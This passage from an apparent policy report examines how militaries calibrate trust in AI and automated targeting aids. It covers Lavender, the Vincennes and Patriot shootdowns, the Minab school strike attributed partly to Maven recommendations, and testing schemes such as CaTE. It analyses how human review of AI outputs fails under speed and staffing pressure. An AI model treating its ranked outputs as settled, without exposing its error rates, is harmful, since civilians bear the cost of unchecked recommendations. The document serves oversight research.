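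When superiors set goals for speed, they also signal how much checking they consider necessary. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, trace a long Israeli effort to produce targets faster. In 2019 Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), set up a division to do this, and by late 2022 he credited it with identifying as many targets in a month as the military had previously found in a year. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, Israel struck 15,000 targets in Gaza in 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. An Israeli colonel said AI had for the first time let the IDF produce new targets faster than it could attack them.

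In principle, a surplus of targets lets commanders strike only the best-supported ones and send the rest back for more work. But if headquarters measures success by the number of targets produced, an analyst who spends an hour on a doubtful target looks slow. The analyst may have an accurate view of the tool and still behave as though it were nearly always right.

Staffing cuts can make an organisation depend on AI performing as expected. Hughes and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could save an intelligence analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research, but warn that checking its output by hand could consume the time saved. If checking takes 20 of the 45 days, a manager who cuts posts based on the full 45 has removed the time for checking. Similar cuts could be risky in the case of the Army exercises, where 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000. A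 cell of 20 may be enough while the software performs well, but it has few people to notice when the software fails or to take over.

### Lavender and the accepted threshold

A headquarters can also decide how much error it will accept. The most direct way is to set the score above which a tool's output counts as a target. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marks individuals in Gaza as possible militants. A companion system, Gospel, marks buildings. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that most public information about these systems comes from +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, which relied partly on interviews with Israeli whistleblowers.

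In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Anonymous intelligence officers told him that the army checked a sample of the names by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct and then authorised wide use of the lists. They said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

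The IDF disputed this account and denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The IDF has acknowledged using AI tools in target identification more generally, so the dispute is over what this system did and how thorough the human review was. Both accounts of the review could be partly true, since a written rule can require an independent examination that takes 20 seconds in practice. Timestamped records of the reviews would settle much of the dispute, but none are public.

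If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A command that knows this and proceeds has an accurate expectation, and the objection to its decision is moral and legal. The expectation gap appears further down the chain, when an officer treats each name as settled because headquarters has approved the list.

An average accuracy of 90 percent also depends on the threshold in place when it was measured. Suppose that 10,000 names score above a strict threshold and 95 percent of them are correct. Headquarters then lowers the threshold to get more targets. This adds 10,000 names, of which only 70 percent are correct, and brings the accuracy of the whole list down to 82.5 percent. An officer who sees only that a person is on the list can't tell which group that person belongs to.

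### Distance between users and developers

The operator and the software developer also need to understand each other, but they may never meet. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that this distance causes military accidents.

Ding is responding to two older theories. According to "normal accidents" theory, accidents are unavoidable in complex systems where a small fault can spread quickly. According to the theory of "high reliability organisations", a good safety culture can prevent them. Ding thinks both theories concentrate on what happens after a system enters service, while much of the danger arises earlier, when officials write the requirements and contractors design the software. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage.

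Military software has typically followed a "waterfall" sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and deployment. Operators get to comment mainly near the end. Ding identifies three ways in which this leads to accidents:

- Developers build confusing screens and controls. An Army psychologist recalled an early interface for the Patriot air-defence system on which an insect could land and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already spent the money.
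- Developers miss hazards that depend on how people really use the system.
- Operators find a hazard during testing or use, but by then the design is too expensive to change.

A failure in the 1991 Gulf War shows how a developer's expectation can be as dangerous as an operator's. A Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The system was reliable enough over short runs, but its timing error grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long without restarting it.

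Ding's remedy is to involve operators early and revise the software repeatedly. He tests the theory on three accidents, including the shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988, and on one success, the software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift. Four cases can show that the mechanism is plausible but not how much it raises the accident rate, because many systems built by the waterfall method have presumably run for years without a disaster. Ding accepts that even well-consulted operators won't foresee every use. Each revision can also make earlier test results and users' experience out of date.

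Closeness to developers can also make people trust a tool too much. Balis and O'Neill found high confidence in the AI decision aids then used in British defence, partly because the few users had helped to build them or knew the people who had. They call this transitive trust. They also describe how French paratroopers lost confidence after machines began packing their parachutes. The army restored it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen machine-packed parachute, which gave the supervisor a strong reason to get the packing right. Knowing a programmer doesn't give that assurance, and few of Maven's 100,000 users can know one.

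### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies have long had rules for communicating uncertainty to their readers. The main American ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive gives analysts seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Analysts must also describe the quality and age of their sources and separate evidence from assumptions.

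Under these rules, an analyst would call the description of the yard "likely" to be right, a much weaker claim than "validated". But someone has to keep the numerical probabilities and multiply them, because passing only the bands from step to step loses too much information. If three independent links are each "very likely", the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 51 to 86 percent, depending on where in the band each falls.

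The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* similarly distinguishes direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the evidence. An analyst might think a launcher is likely to be present but have low confidence in that estimate because it comes from one blurred image. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing them.

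A National Intelligence University paper (2024), which uses information up to April 2019, found that the directive governing analytic products had never defined high, moderate and low confidence. Agencies used different criteria, senior readers complained, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. If most reports carry the same confidence level, the level can't help a reader decide which ones to question. The directive also wouldn't cover a box on a targeting map that reaches a commander without going through an analytic product, as may happen.

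### What British officials asked for

The CETaS study looked at how such rules might work for AI. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an election security exercise with 16 senior British officials. The exercise used output from a fictional but plausible classifier.

The officials questioned the AI-based intelligence much harder than they normally question other sources. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to determine its cause. They saw its output as a good reason to investigate but not enough, on its own, to justify high-stakes action. All were uncomfortable with models nobody could interpret, though only a minority asked about things like training or past use. The officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official admitted to knowing too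 little about AI to feel able to decide.

The officials knew that AI was involved and that researchers were watching, which may explain why they were more sceptical than the commander who accepts "validated target" at face value. A reader can't be sceptical of a model that the report no longer mentions. The same senior person might therefore expect too little from intelligence labelled as AI, but too much once the label has been removed.

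Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages, which they call dimensionality reduction. The analyst starts with detailed measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduces them to two, the model's accuracy and its historical consistency. The analyst then combines these into one rating of statistical confidence, which helps determine the standard likelihood terms and confidence statement in the final report. Readers who want more detail can ask for a technical annex, and experts would offer short briefings before major decisions.

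The scheme is still uncertainty absorption, but it is deliberate and traceable. Someone who has seen the error rates writes the summary, and the scheme preserves the details left out. Its weakness is that officials get the annex only on request, and those who most need it may not know what to ask. A single rating of the model's average performance can also mislead a reader who applies it to one alarm, especially where real targets are rare.

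Most participants thought that a final report need only mention that AI had been used, since the analyst remains responsible for weighing its limits. Some worried that describing a tool in detail would lead readers to give it too much weight. A brief mention seems reasonable when AI has only helped to sort documents. But when a conclusion depends on the model being right, readers ought to know that, along with the model's error rate in similar conditions. It is not yet clear that better figures would help even the analysts, because Pacific Northwest National Laboratory researchers report that nobody has established how analysts use the uncertainty information that AI models produce, or how it affects their reliance on the models.

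### Engineers or warfighters?

Someone also has to decide what a tool must do to count as trustworthy. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) describes three competing answers. Engineers would emphasise laboratory testing and resistance to tampering. Lawyers and compliance officials would emphasise explanations and human oversight. Operators would ask whether the tool is reliable and easy to use in the field, and would show their trust by adopting it.

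Plummer, a former Army officer who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants the operators' definition to take priority. He complains that the Pentagon keeps buying equipment that passes its reviews and fails in use, such as radios that worked in the laboratory and overheated in the field. He wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production. He would also give the Pentagon's chief AI officer the power to settle conflicts between the definitions and to hold back systems that operators do not trust.

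Plummer is right that a laboratory score means little if the tool stops working when the network fails, and Ding's cases support consulting operators early. Using operators' confidence as the standard for approving a tool is riskier. Operators can overestimate a tool for years if its errors never come to light, and the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as tested even though it was no more accurate. Plummer suggests four questions to make operators' trust measurable, covering performance with poor communications, mental workload, integration with other systems and whether the tool fails gracefully. None directly covers how often the output is right. The chief AI officer, the proposed arbiter, also has a conflict of interest, because the job includes getting the same software to more users.

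Hughes and colleagues lean towards the engineers. They recommend a formal accreditation scheme in which technical authorities help test models against minimum standards, while each organisation checks whether a model suits its particular problem. Several of the senior officials in their exercise wanted something similar. The danger, as Plummer describes it, is that people far from the test mistake a stamp of approval for evidence of how the model will perform in their own conditions.

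Much of the dispute eases if each group answers the question it has evidence for. Testers with an answer key can measure how often the tool is right, and operators can judge whether they can use it under pressure. A tool should have to pass both assessments. Comparing the results also shows when operators rate a tool far more highly than its test results justify. Such a tool would pass easily under a rule that rewards operator confidence alone.

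## Three military failures: Iran Air Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab school

Investigators of a real accident have to work out both what the system showed and what people believed about it, whereas an experimenter who gives people an AI's advice already knows whether the advice was right. The three cases here span 38 years. Two involved air-defence systems that followed fixed rules, and the third involved Maven. In each case, someone had the power to stop the attack but did not.

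### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps the crew identify them and guides missiles towards them.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, reports that Aegis worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, as it might in an attack. They had reason to expect an attack because they were fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had suggested an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier.

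Crootof (2026), a law professor, gives a conflicting account in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. In this version, Aegis marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and the crew deferred to the icon despite contrary evidence, such as the aircraft's size. Crootof calls automation bias (too much trust in automation) a primary cause, while Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the same accident as an example of bias against automation.

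Both accounts may be partly right. When Aegis is in manual mode, a crew member examines each radar track and labels it as friendly, unknown or hostile. An icon can therefore show a crew member's mistake even when the altitude and transponder data for that track are correct. A sailor who trusts the icon is relying on a colleague's judgment, even if he appears to be relying on the machine.

If the underlying data were correct, the crew did not simply defer to Aegis, but that does not mean they distrusted it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that the crew seem not to have recognised the information, and someone can misread an altitude without distrusting the instrument. There would be a negative expectation gap only if the crew had read the correct data, understood them and expected them to be wrong, and nobody has established that they did.

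In *Machine Failing*, Ding puts more of the blame on design. He argues that when investigators conclude that software performed flawlessly, they usually mean only that the code met its written requirements. Software can also fail its users by making important information hard to find. The Aegis displays of 1988 did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle. The best-supported explanation is that a crew expecting an attack misread correct data, and that the display made the data easier to misread.

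Navy training encouraged scepticism towards the equipment. A 1991 manual quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warns sailors that the device for identifying friendly aircraft may well be malfunctioning, but also that they must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the correct response does not arrive. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is better evidence of the Navy's general attitude than of this crew's training. Its rule also creates a danger, because crews following it would treat an airliner with a broken transponder as hostile.

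### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

The Army expected Patriot to be fast and mostly right. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, mainly because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide. In this mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, despite its failure at Dhahran, and training consisted largely of rote drills. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, all this biased crews towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without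 question".

Iraq fired far fewer ballistic missiles in 2003 than in 1991. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and put the 2003 ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If even one friendly flight in 4,000 were misidentified, there would be about as many false alarms as missiles, so a crew could easily overestimate how many of its alarms were real.

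The board described a series of human and machine failures that happened to coincide, rather than a single cause. It judged Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software unsuited to the mission. It called for better identification of friendly aircraft and for more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

Taking Patriot out of automatic mode would not have prevented all of the incidents, because in some of them it was already in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. One researcher later concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

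The crews may not have trusted Patriot as completely as their actions suggest. Suppose a crew thinks a track has a 30 percent chance of being a missile that would kill 20 soldiers and a 70 percent chance of being a friendly jet with two people aboard. If its interceptors always hit, firing would lead to 1.4 deaths on average and holding fire would lead to 6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a crew could fire at an aircraft it thought was probably friendly. Still, the Army's guidance and drills make misplaced trust the more likely explanation for the 2003 shootdowns.

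### How the Army and the Navy ran similar technology

Patriot and Aegis can both track aircraft and missiles, identify them, rank the threats and, if the crew allows it, fire without human action. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | A single mode identifies every track | Separate functions query aircraft, identify tracks and remove clutter, and the crew can switch on any or all of them |
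| Firing without human action | Possible, and an operator can stop it | Possible, and an operator can stop it |
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default, according to the 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode |
| Training | Mostly rote drills | Warnings that equipment fails, and emphasis on the sailor's own responsibility |
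| Error in the best-known accident | The crew accepted a false identification | The crew misread correct data |

The comparison shows that a military service can shape how its people rely on a machine without changing the machine. New Patriot operators and new Aegis sailors acquire different expectations from their units before they see how often their systems are right.

The accidents are much weaker evidence about which approach is safer. They happened 15 years apart, in different wars, and nobody has published how many aircraft each system tracked without incident. The *Vincennes* killed nearly a hundred times as many people as the Patriot batteries did, mainly because an airliner carries more people than a fighter. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude only that neither approach is fail-safe, and that the Army and the Navy have each used their system successfully for decades.

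Having several people identify a track is also less of a safeguard than it seems if they rely on one another's reports. Once someone announces that an aircraft is descending, the next sailor may interpret everything else to fit that report.

### The Minab school: what is public

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood a few yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once been part of the base. ProPublica reports that visual investigations found that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013.

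Counts of the dead vary:

- Minab's prosecutor gave 156, including 120 schoolchildren. The breakdown in Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, adds up to 155.
- A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 in its September report, including 123 children.
- Iranian health officials gave more than 165 in the first days of the war, according to ProPublica.
- The chair of the UN mission gave more than 168 in March, as UN News (2026) reported.
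- Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, gave more than 175 students and teachers, as RTHK (2026) reported.

The figure of 157 is probably the best. It is more recent than the others from the mission and from Iranian officials in March, and the mission reached it by lowering its own earlier number.

President Trump first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the military had still not officially accepted responsibility, even though Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures.

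The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Minab school strike. Lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the Pentagon also delayed a related intelligence review (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). The findings were still unreleased more than three weeks after the vote, according to a Newsweek analysis of 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

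The UN mission's report is therefore the fullest official account so far. Its investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. They concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school, and rejected the possibility that the missiles had been meant for the base next door. In their view, the US had aimed at the building without properly checking what it was. They thought outdated intelligence was probably part of the reason.

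Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, summarises this as a finding that the US "intentionally targeted" a school building, but the passages it quotes are narrower. The mission found that the US had acted recklessly, "beyond mere negligence", and had failed to identify the building as a school. So the attack on the building was deliberate, but the mission did not conclude that the attackers knew it was full of children. News accounts also differ on which crime the mission cited, though the two charges can overlap. Anzalone and Shalev quote the mission as citing an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes it as citing an attack directed at a civilian object.

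### What officials told reporters

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from people who spoke to journalists. Their accounts agree that American target records still described the school as a military site.

The most detailed account comes from a Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder summarises. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The system behind it dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing weaknesses in 2020.

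The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to 2019, the year the analyst noticed the changes. The age of the imagery alone does not explain the mistake, because an image taken at the right time that year could have revealed the changes to someone with a reason to look closely.

Albergotti, writing for Semafor in March, describes how the site probably ended up in the strike plan. The compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance from a list the US has built up over decades. Military lawyers can examine the list, and experts said planners would have removed the site if anyone had identified it as a school. People would also have checked the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for a computer vision comparison of old and new satellite images, which would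 have shown new walls and a separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone asked. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so an internet search might also have caught the error.

Target vetting, the optional check of the underlying intelligence, was another chance to catch the error. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether it vetted this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. That comment is much stronger evidence of what the official thought commanders should do than of whether they vetted this target.

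The pace of the war may have made the final review worse. According to O'Connor, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators had very little time to confirm that a target was legitimate.

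Time pressure explains less about the Minab strike than it would about a strike on a moving target, because the military had years to correct the record. Even the final review was feasible in principle. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each of 1,000 targets with recent imagery, the work would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A large command could assign enough analysts if it thought the check was worthwhile.

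The US military had fewer people responsible for identifying civilian sites when the Iran war began. In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to reduce civilian harm, which grew to about 200 staff. Before a campaign, they were supposed to map where civilians lived and worked and update the list of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 percent of the programme was gone by the start of the war. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Bloomberg later reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the Minab school site, and linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

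Former staff believe their work could have made a difference. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports their claim. At an hour per target, ten people could review 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need 25. Planning for the campaign probably began months before the strikes, so the larger team would have had time. It is harder to say whether that team would have spotted this school. ProPublica reports that it was unclear whether the school was on the no-strike list.

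### The dispute over AI's part

The accounts disagree most about AI, partly because they run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that a chatbot chose the school is the weakest, and no public evidence traces the choice to Anthropic's Claude in particular. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which language models scan and summarise documents, and says they cannot yet make targeting decisions. Defense One (2026) similarly objects that Claude was only one part of the larger Maven system.

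A second claim is that Maven recommended the site. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for the first day. This is compatible with Semafor's account of a list that people had compiled over decades, because Maven could have taken an old entry from the database and put it near the top of a new list. Klare, describing a preliminary Central Command assessment, also mentions an outdated map and an AI-generated target list that people did not supervise adequately.

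The third claim is that staff relied too heavily on that recommendation. In March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources said much the same. In September Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

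The March sources mainly explained how a false entry got into the database and stayed there, while Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it before the strike. People can be responsible for the bad data and still have trusted the software too much when it returned that data in a ranked list.

Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight than the March sources on over-reliance, because they took part in the review, which had barely begun when the March sources spoke. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and the review remains secret. Everyone involved also has an interest in where the blame falls, since blaming an analyst's mistake protects an expensive programme and blaming the programme protects the people who approved the target.

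The mistake could also have survived without over-reliance on Maven. According to the Los Angeles Times, people had reviewed the building several times and left the entry unchanged. An old-fashioned target list with the same entry could have led to the same strike. To show that Maven made things worse, investigators would have to establish that, without it, staff would have looked at the underlying record and had some chance of noticing the problem. Maven's logs might help if they show who opened the record and for how long.

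Albergotti also suggests that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than a human team can. That may be true of an AI system instructed to look for schools. But if Bloomberg is right, an AI-enabled system recommended the site as a target. A tool that ranks targets using a database does not necessarily check the database for errors.

So far, there is good evidence that the record was outdated, and it is plausible that Maven recommended the site. It is also plausible, though less certain, that Maven's users trusted it too much. If they did, the expectation gap was about the input data. They may have assumed that somebody had confirmed the current use of each site on Maven's list.

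Others have argued over who made the decision, but their accounts are all consistent with staff approving a recommendation without checking it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision, and did not report that software had ordered the attack. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do.

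According to RTHK, Araghchi argued that the strike must have been deliberate because countries boasting of the most advanced systems and the most precise data could not have hit a school by accident. He was accusing an enemy, and his argument assumes that advanced technology rules out such accidents. The evidence contradicts that assumption, since a precise missile hits whatever coordinates it receives, including wrong ones. Governments that advertise their systems as nearly infallible make his argument easier to believe.

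### Crootof's case against the institution

Crootof thinks the argument over AI misses the main failure. The US had misidentified and killed civilians long before Maven reached its present form. Crootof cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten. In both, operators interpreted ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. AI can repeat such mistakes faster and on a larger scale, and human approval does not reliably stop them.

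Crootof also argues that the Pentagon knew a good deal about preventing these mistakes. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The civilian-harm programme was meant to apply that knowledge, and its plan included using AI to reduce the risk. Under Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon then dismantled the programme. Crootof concludes that the department is responsible for a process it had the means to improve. She also wants a system for compensating civilians harmed by wartime accidents, partly because current law gives armed forces little incentive to prevent unintended deaths.

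Crootof's article, published in April before Bloomberg's report and the UN mission's findings, allows that AI might have played a part. Over-reliance on AI would strengthen the article's case, because an institution decides how many people review targets and whether they have time to disagree with the software, just as the Army decided how Patriot crews would train. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, made a criticism that extends well beyond the recent cuts. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that commands have no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence.

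Special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, which Crootof cites as a sign that protecting civilians also makes forces more effective. This is weaker than her other evidence because better intelligence would improve both figures at once, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. Blaming the institution also does not settle what it should do about the tool, since a new civilian-harm team might still use a list whose entries look more reliable than they are. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would help prevent such harm, so they do not get them.

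### What the cases share and where they differ

In all three cases, there was a human check, and people had correct information that could have stopped the attack. They also had a reason to believe the wrong interpretation. The *Vincennes* was under threat, the Patriot crews were watching for missiles, and the school stood next to a real military base.

| | *Vincennes* | Patriot | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
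| What people did with the information | Misread or set aside correct data | Accepted false alarms | Acted on an unverified record |
| Where they could have found correct information | On the ship's own consoles | From the aircraft's commanders and flight plans | In an unconnected intelligence tool and on public maps |
| Time in which to find it | Minutes | Seconds or minutes | Years |
| Likely expectation gap | Unclear, perhaps negative | Positive, about the alarms | Positive, about the data behind the target |

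No single instruction about trust would have prevented all three failures. Telling people to believe the system's data might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot shootdowns more likely. Telling them to be more sceptical might have helped the Patriot crews if they had time to consult someone else. At Minab, general scepticism would have helped only if it led someone to ask when the target record was last checked.

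The cases also differ in how easily the military could discover its mistake. When an airliner or fighter goes missing, the military learns within hours that it misidentified the aircraft. At Minab the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so the strike would have passed a check of only whether they had reached the intended coordinates.

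## Testing before use and reporting the results to users

A good test programme lets people put a number on how reliable they expect a tool to be for a stated task under stated conditions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into claims, evidence and argument. A claim states what must hold for the tool to be acceptable. Evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why those observations support the claim about how the tool will perform in the field. The paper's greatest concern is the argument, because test conditions may not match those in the field.

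### From a test to an expectation

Testers and users first have to agree on the task. "Finds armoured vehicles" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which vehicles count or how much of one must be visible. The definition should also cover how the output will be used, because a tool that raises many false alarms can still be useful for showing analysts where to look, but not for feeding a strike list. Testers and users then list the conditions the unit expects to face, including difficult ones.

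Next, testers run the tool by itself on many cases. The Department of Defense's main manual for this, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), separates four sets of data. Developers train the model with the first and tune it with the second. They share the third with testers so that both sides measure the same thing. Testers keep the fourth to themselves, and none of its examples may appear in the other three. Otherwise a developer could keep adjusting the model until it did well on the testers' examples, perhaps without meaning to.

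The manual also calls for the held-back set to include unfamiliar conditions and to allow for erroneous inputs. For software that ranks targets, testers could mix out-of-date records with good ones and count how many reach the top of the list. This might catch the kind of error that officials blame for the Minab strike.

Testers then give the tool to the people who will use it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) points out that trials with users are hard to design, because most AI needs many test cases and people can get through only a few. Suppose 24 analysts each review 60 alarms, of which 95 percent are right. Each analyst sees three false alarms, and the whole trial yields only 72. If testers make half the alarms false, they get 720, but the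 analysts will soon notice and start checking everything. One solution is to run a long session with errors as rare as in the field, to see whether attention lapses, and a shorter one with many errors, to see which kinds analysts can recognise.

The test workload should be realistic, with the usual number of alarms per hour, the usual interruptions and a full shift. A comparison group should do the same work without the tool, because even a mediocre tool may do better than the unit's current method. Testers should also ask each analyst, before and after the test, how many of the next 100 alarms will be right. Subtracting the measured rate from each estimate gives the expectation gap and takes almost no extra effort.

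The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance range, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour. Its list also includes "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but that confidence can be unjustified. These requirements come close to a comparison between what users expect and what testers found, but the list does not include one.

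Last, testers report what they found and what they did not test. Users will otherwise tend to fill the blanks with the average.

### CaTE and the measurement of trust

In 2023, the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). In a podcast that year, SEI researchers discussed how to measure an AI system's trustworthiness (SEI, 2023). According to the episode's summary, building appropriate trust means managing expectations of what AI can realistically deliver.

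Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice published the centre's guidebook in April 2025, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). It is about lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, so applying it to a decision-support system takes some translation. The guidebook gives recommendations for developing such weapons and for four kinds of check, and considers both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. For a tool like Maven, the checks would work roughly like this:

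1. Testing produces data on how the tool behaves under stated conditions.
2. Evaluation compares those data with stated criteria.
3. Verification establishes whether the developers built what the specification describes.
4. Validation establishes whether the tool does what its users need.

Software that correctly returns whatever a target database contains could pass verification but fail validation if its users need recently confirmed targets.

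An Army laboratory took on the job of measuring trust for CaTE. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, which became more realistic as the work went on:

- Thirteen soldiers planned attacks in a table-top wargame, first without robots and then with the robots that planners expect by 2030 and 2040.
- Ten experienced soldiers watched four demonstrations of drones, including explanations of failures.
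- Twenty-six used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in a virtual environment, where researchers measured performance and reliance as well as trust.
- Eighteen took part in field exercises with simulated munitions. Researchers questioned them before and after training, and again after missions.
- Twenty-three tried out networked equipment, including AI-enabled mission-planning software.
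- Twenty-four took part in live-fire events, where three groups used a drone that performed with varying success.

The last event also tested the equipment. The drone trials ended when all three drones had broken, and because the robot malfunctioned, only four of its six users completed a round of practice.

The questionnaire also had problems. Soldiers had to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", for example in covering fire or avoiding friendly casualties. The researchers analysed which answers went together and found one group about following the mission plan, one about danger and one about how the device compares with a soldier. A fourth group made little sense, because positive questions about trust counted negatively. To their credit, Mezzacappa and colleagues published their conclusion that this version may not clearly measure trust. They suspect that some questions were confusing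 or asked two things at once.

Even a good questionnaire would supply only part of what calibration requires, because a trust score of four out of five can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 85 percent. The virtual and live-fire events are more promising, because researchers could compare soldiers' trust with how well the equipment worked. The researchers were still analysing the data when the paper appeared.

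### A specimen reliability statement

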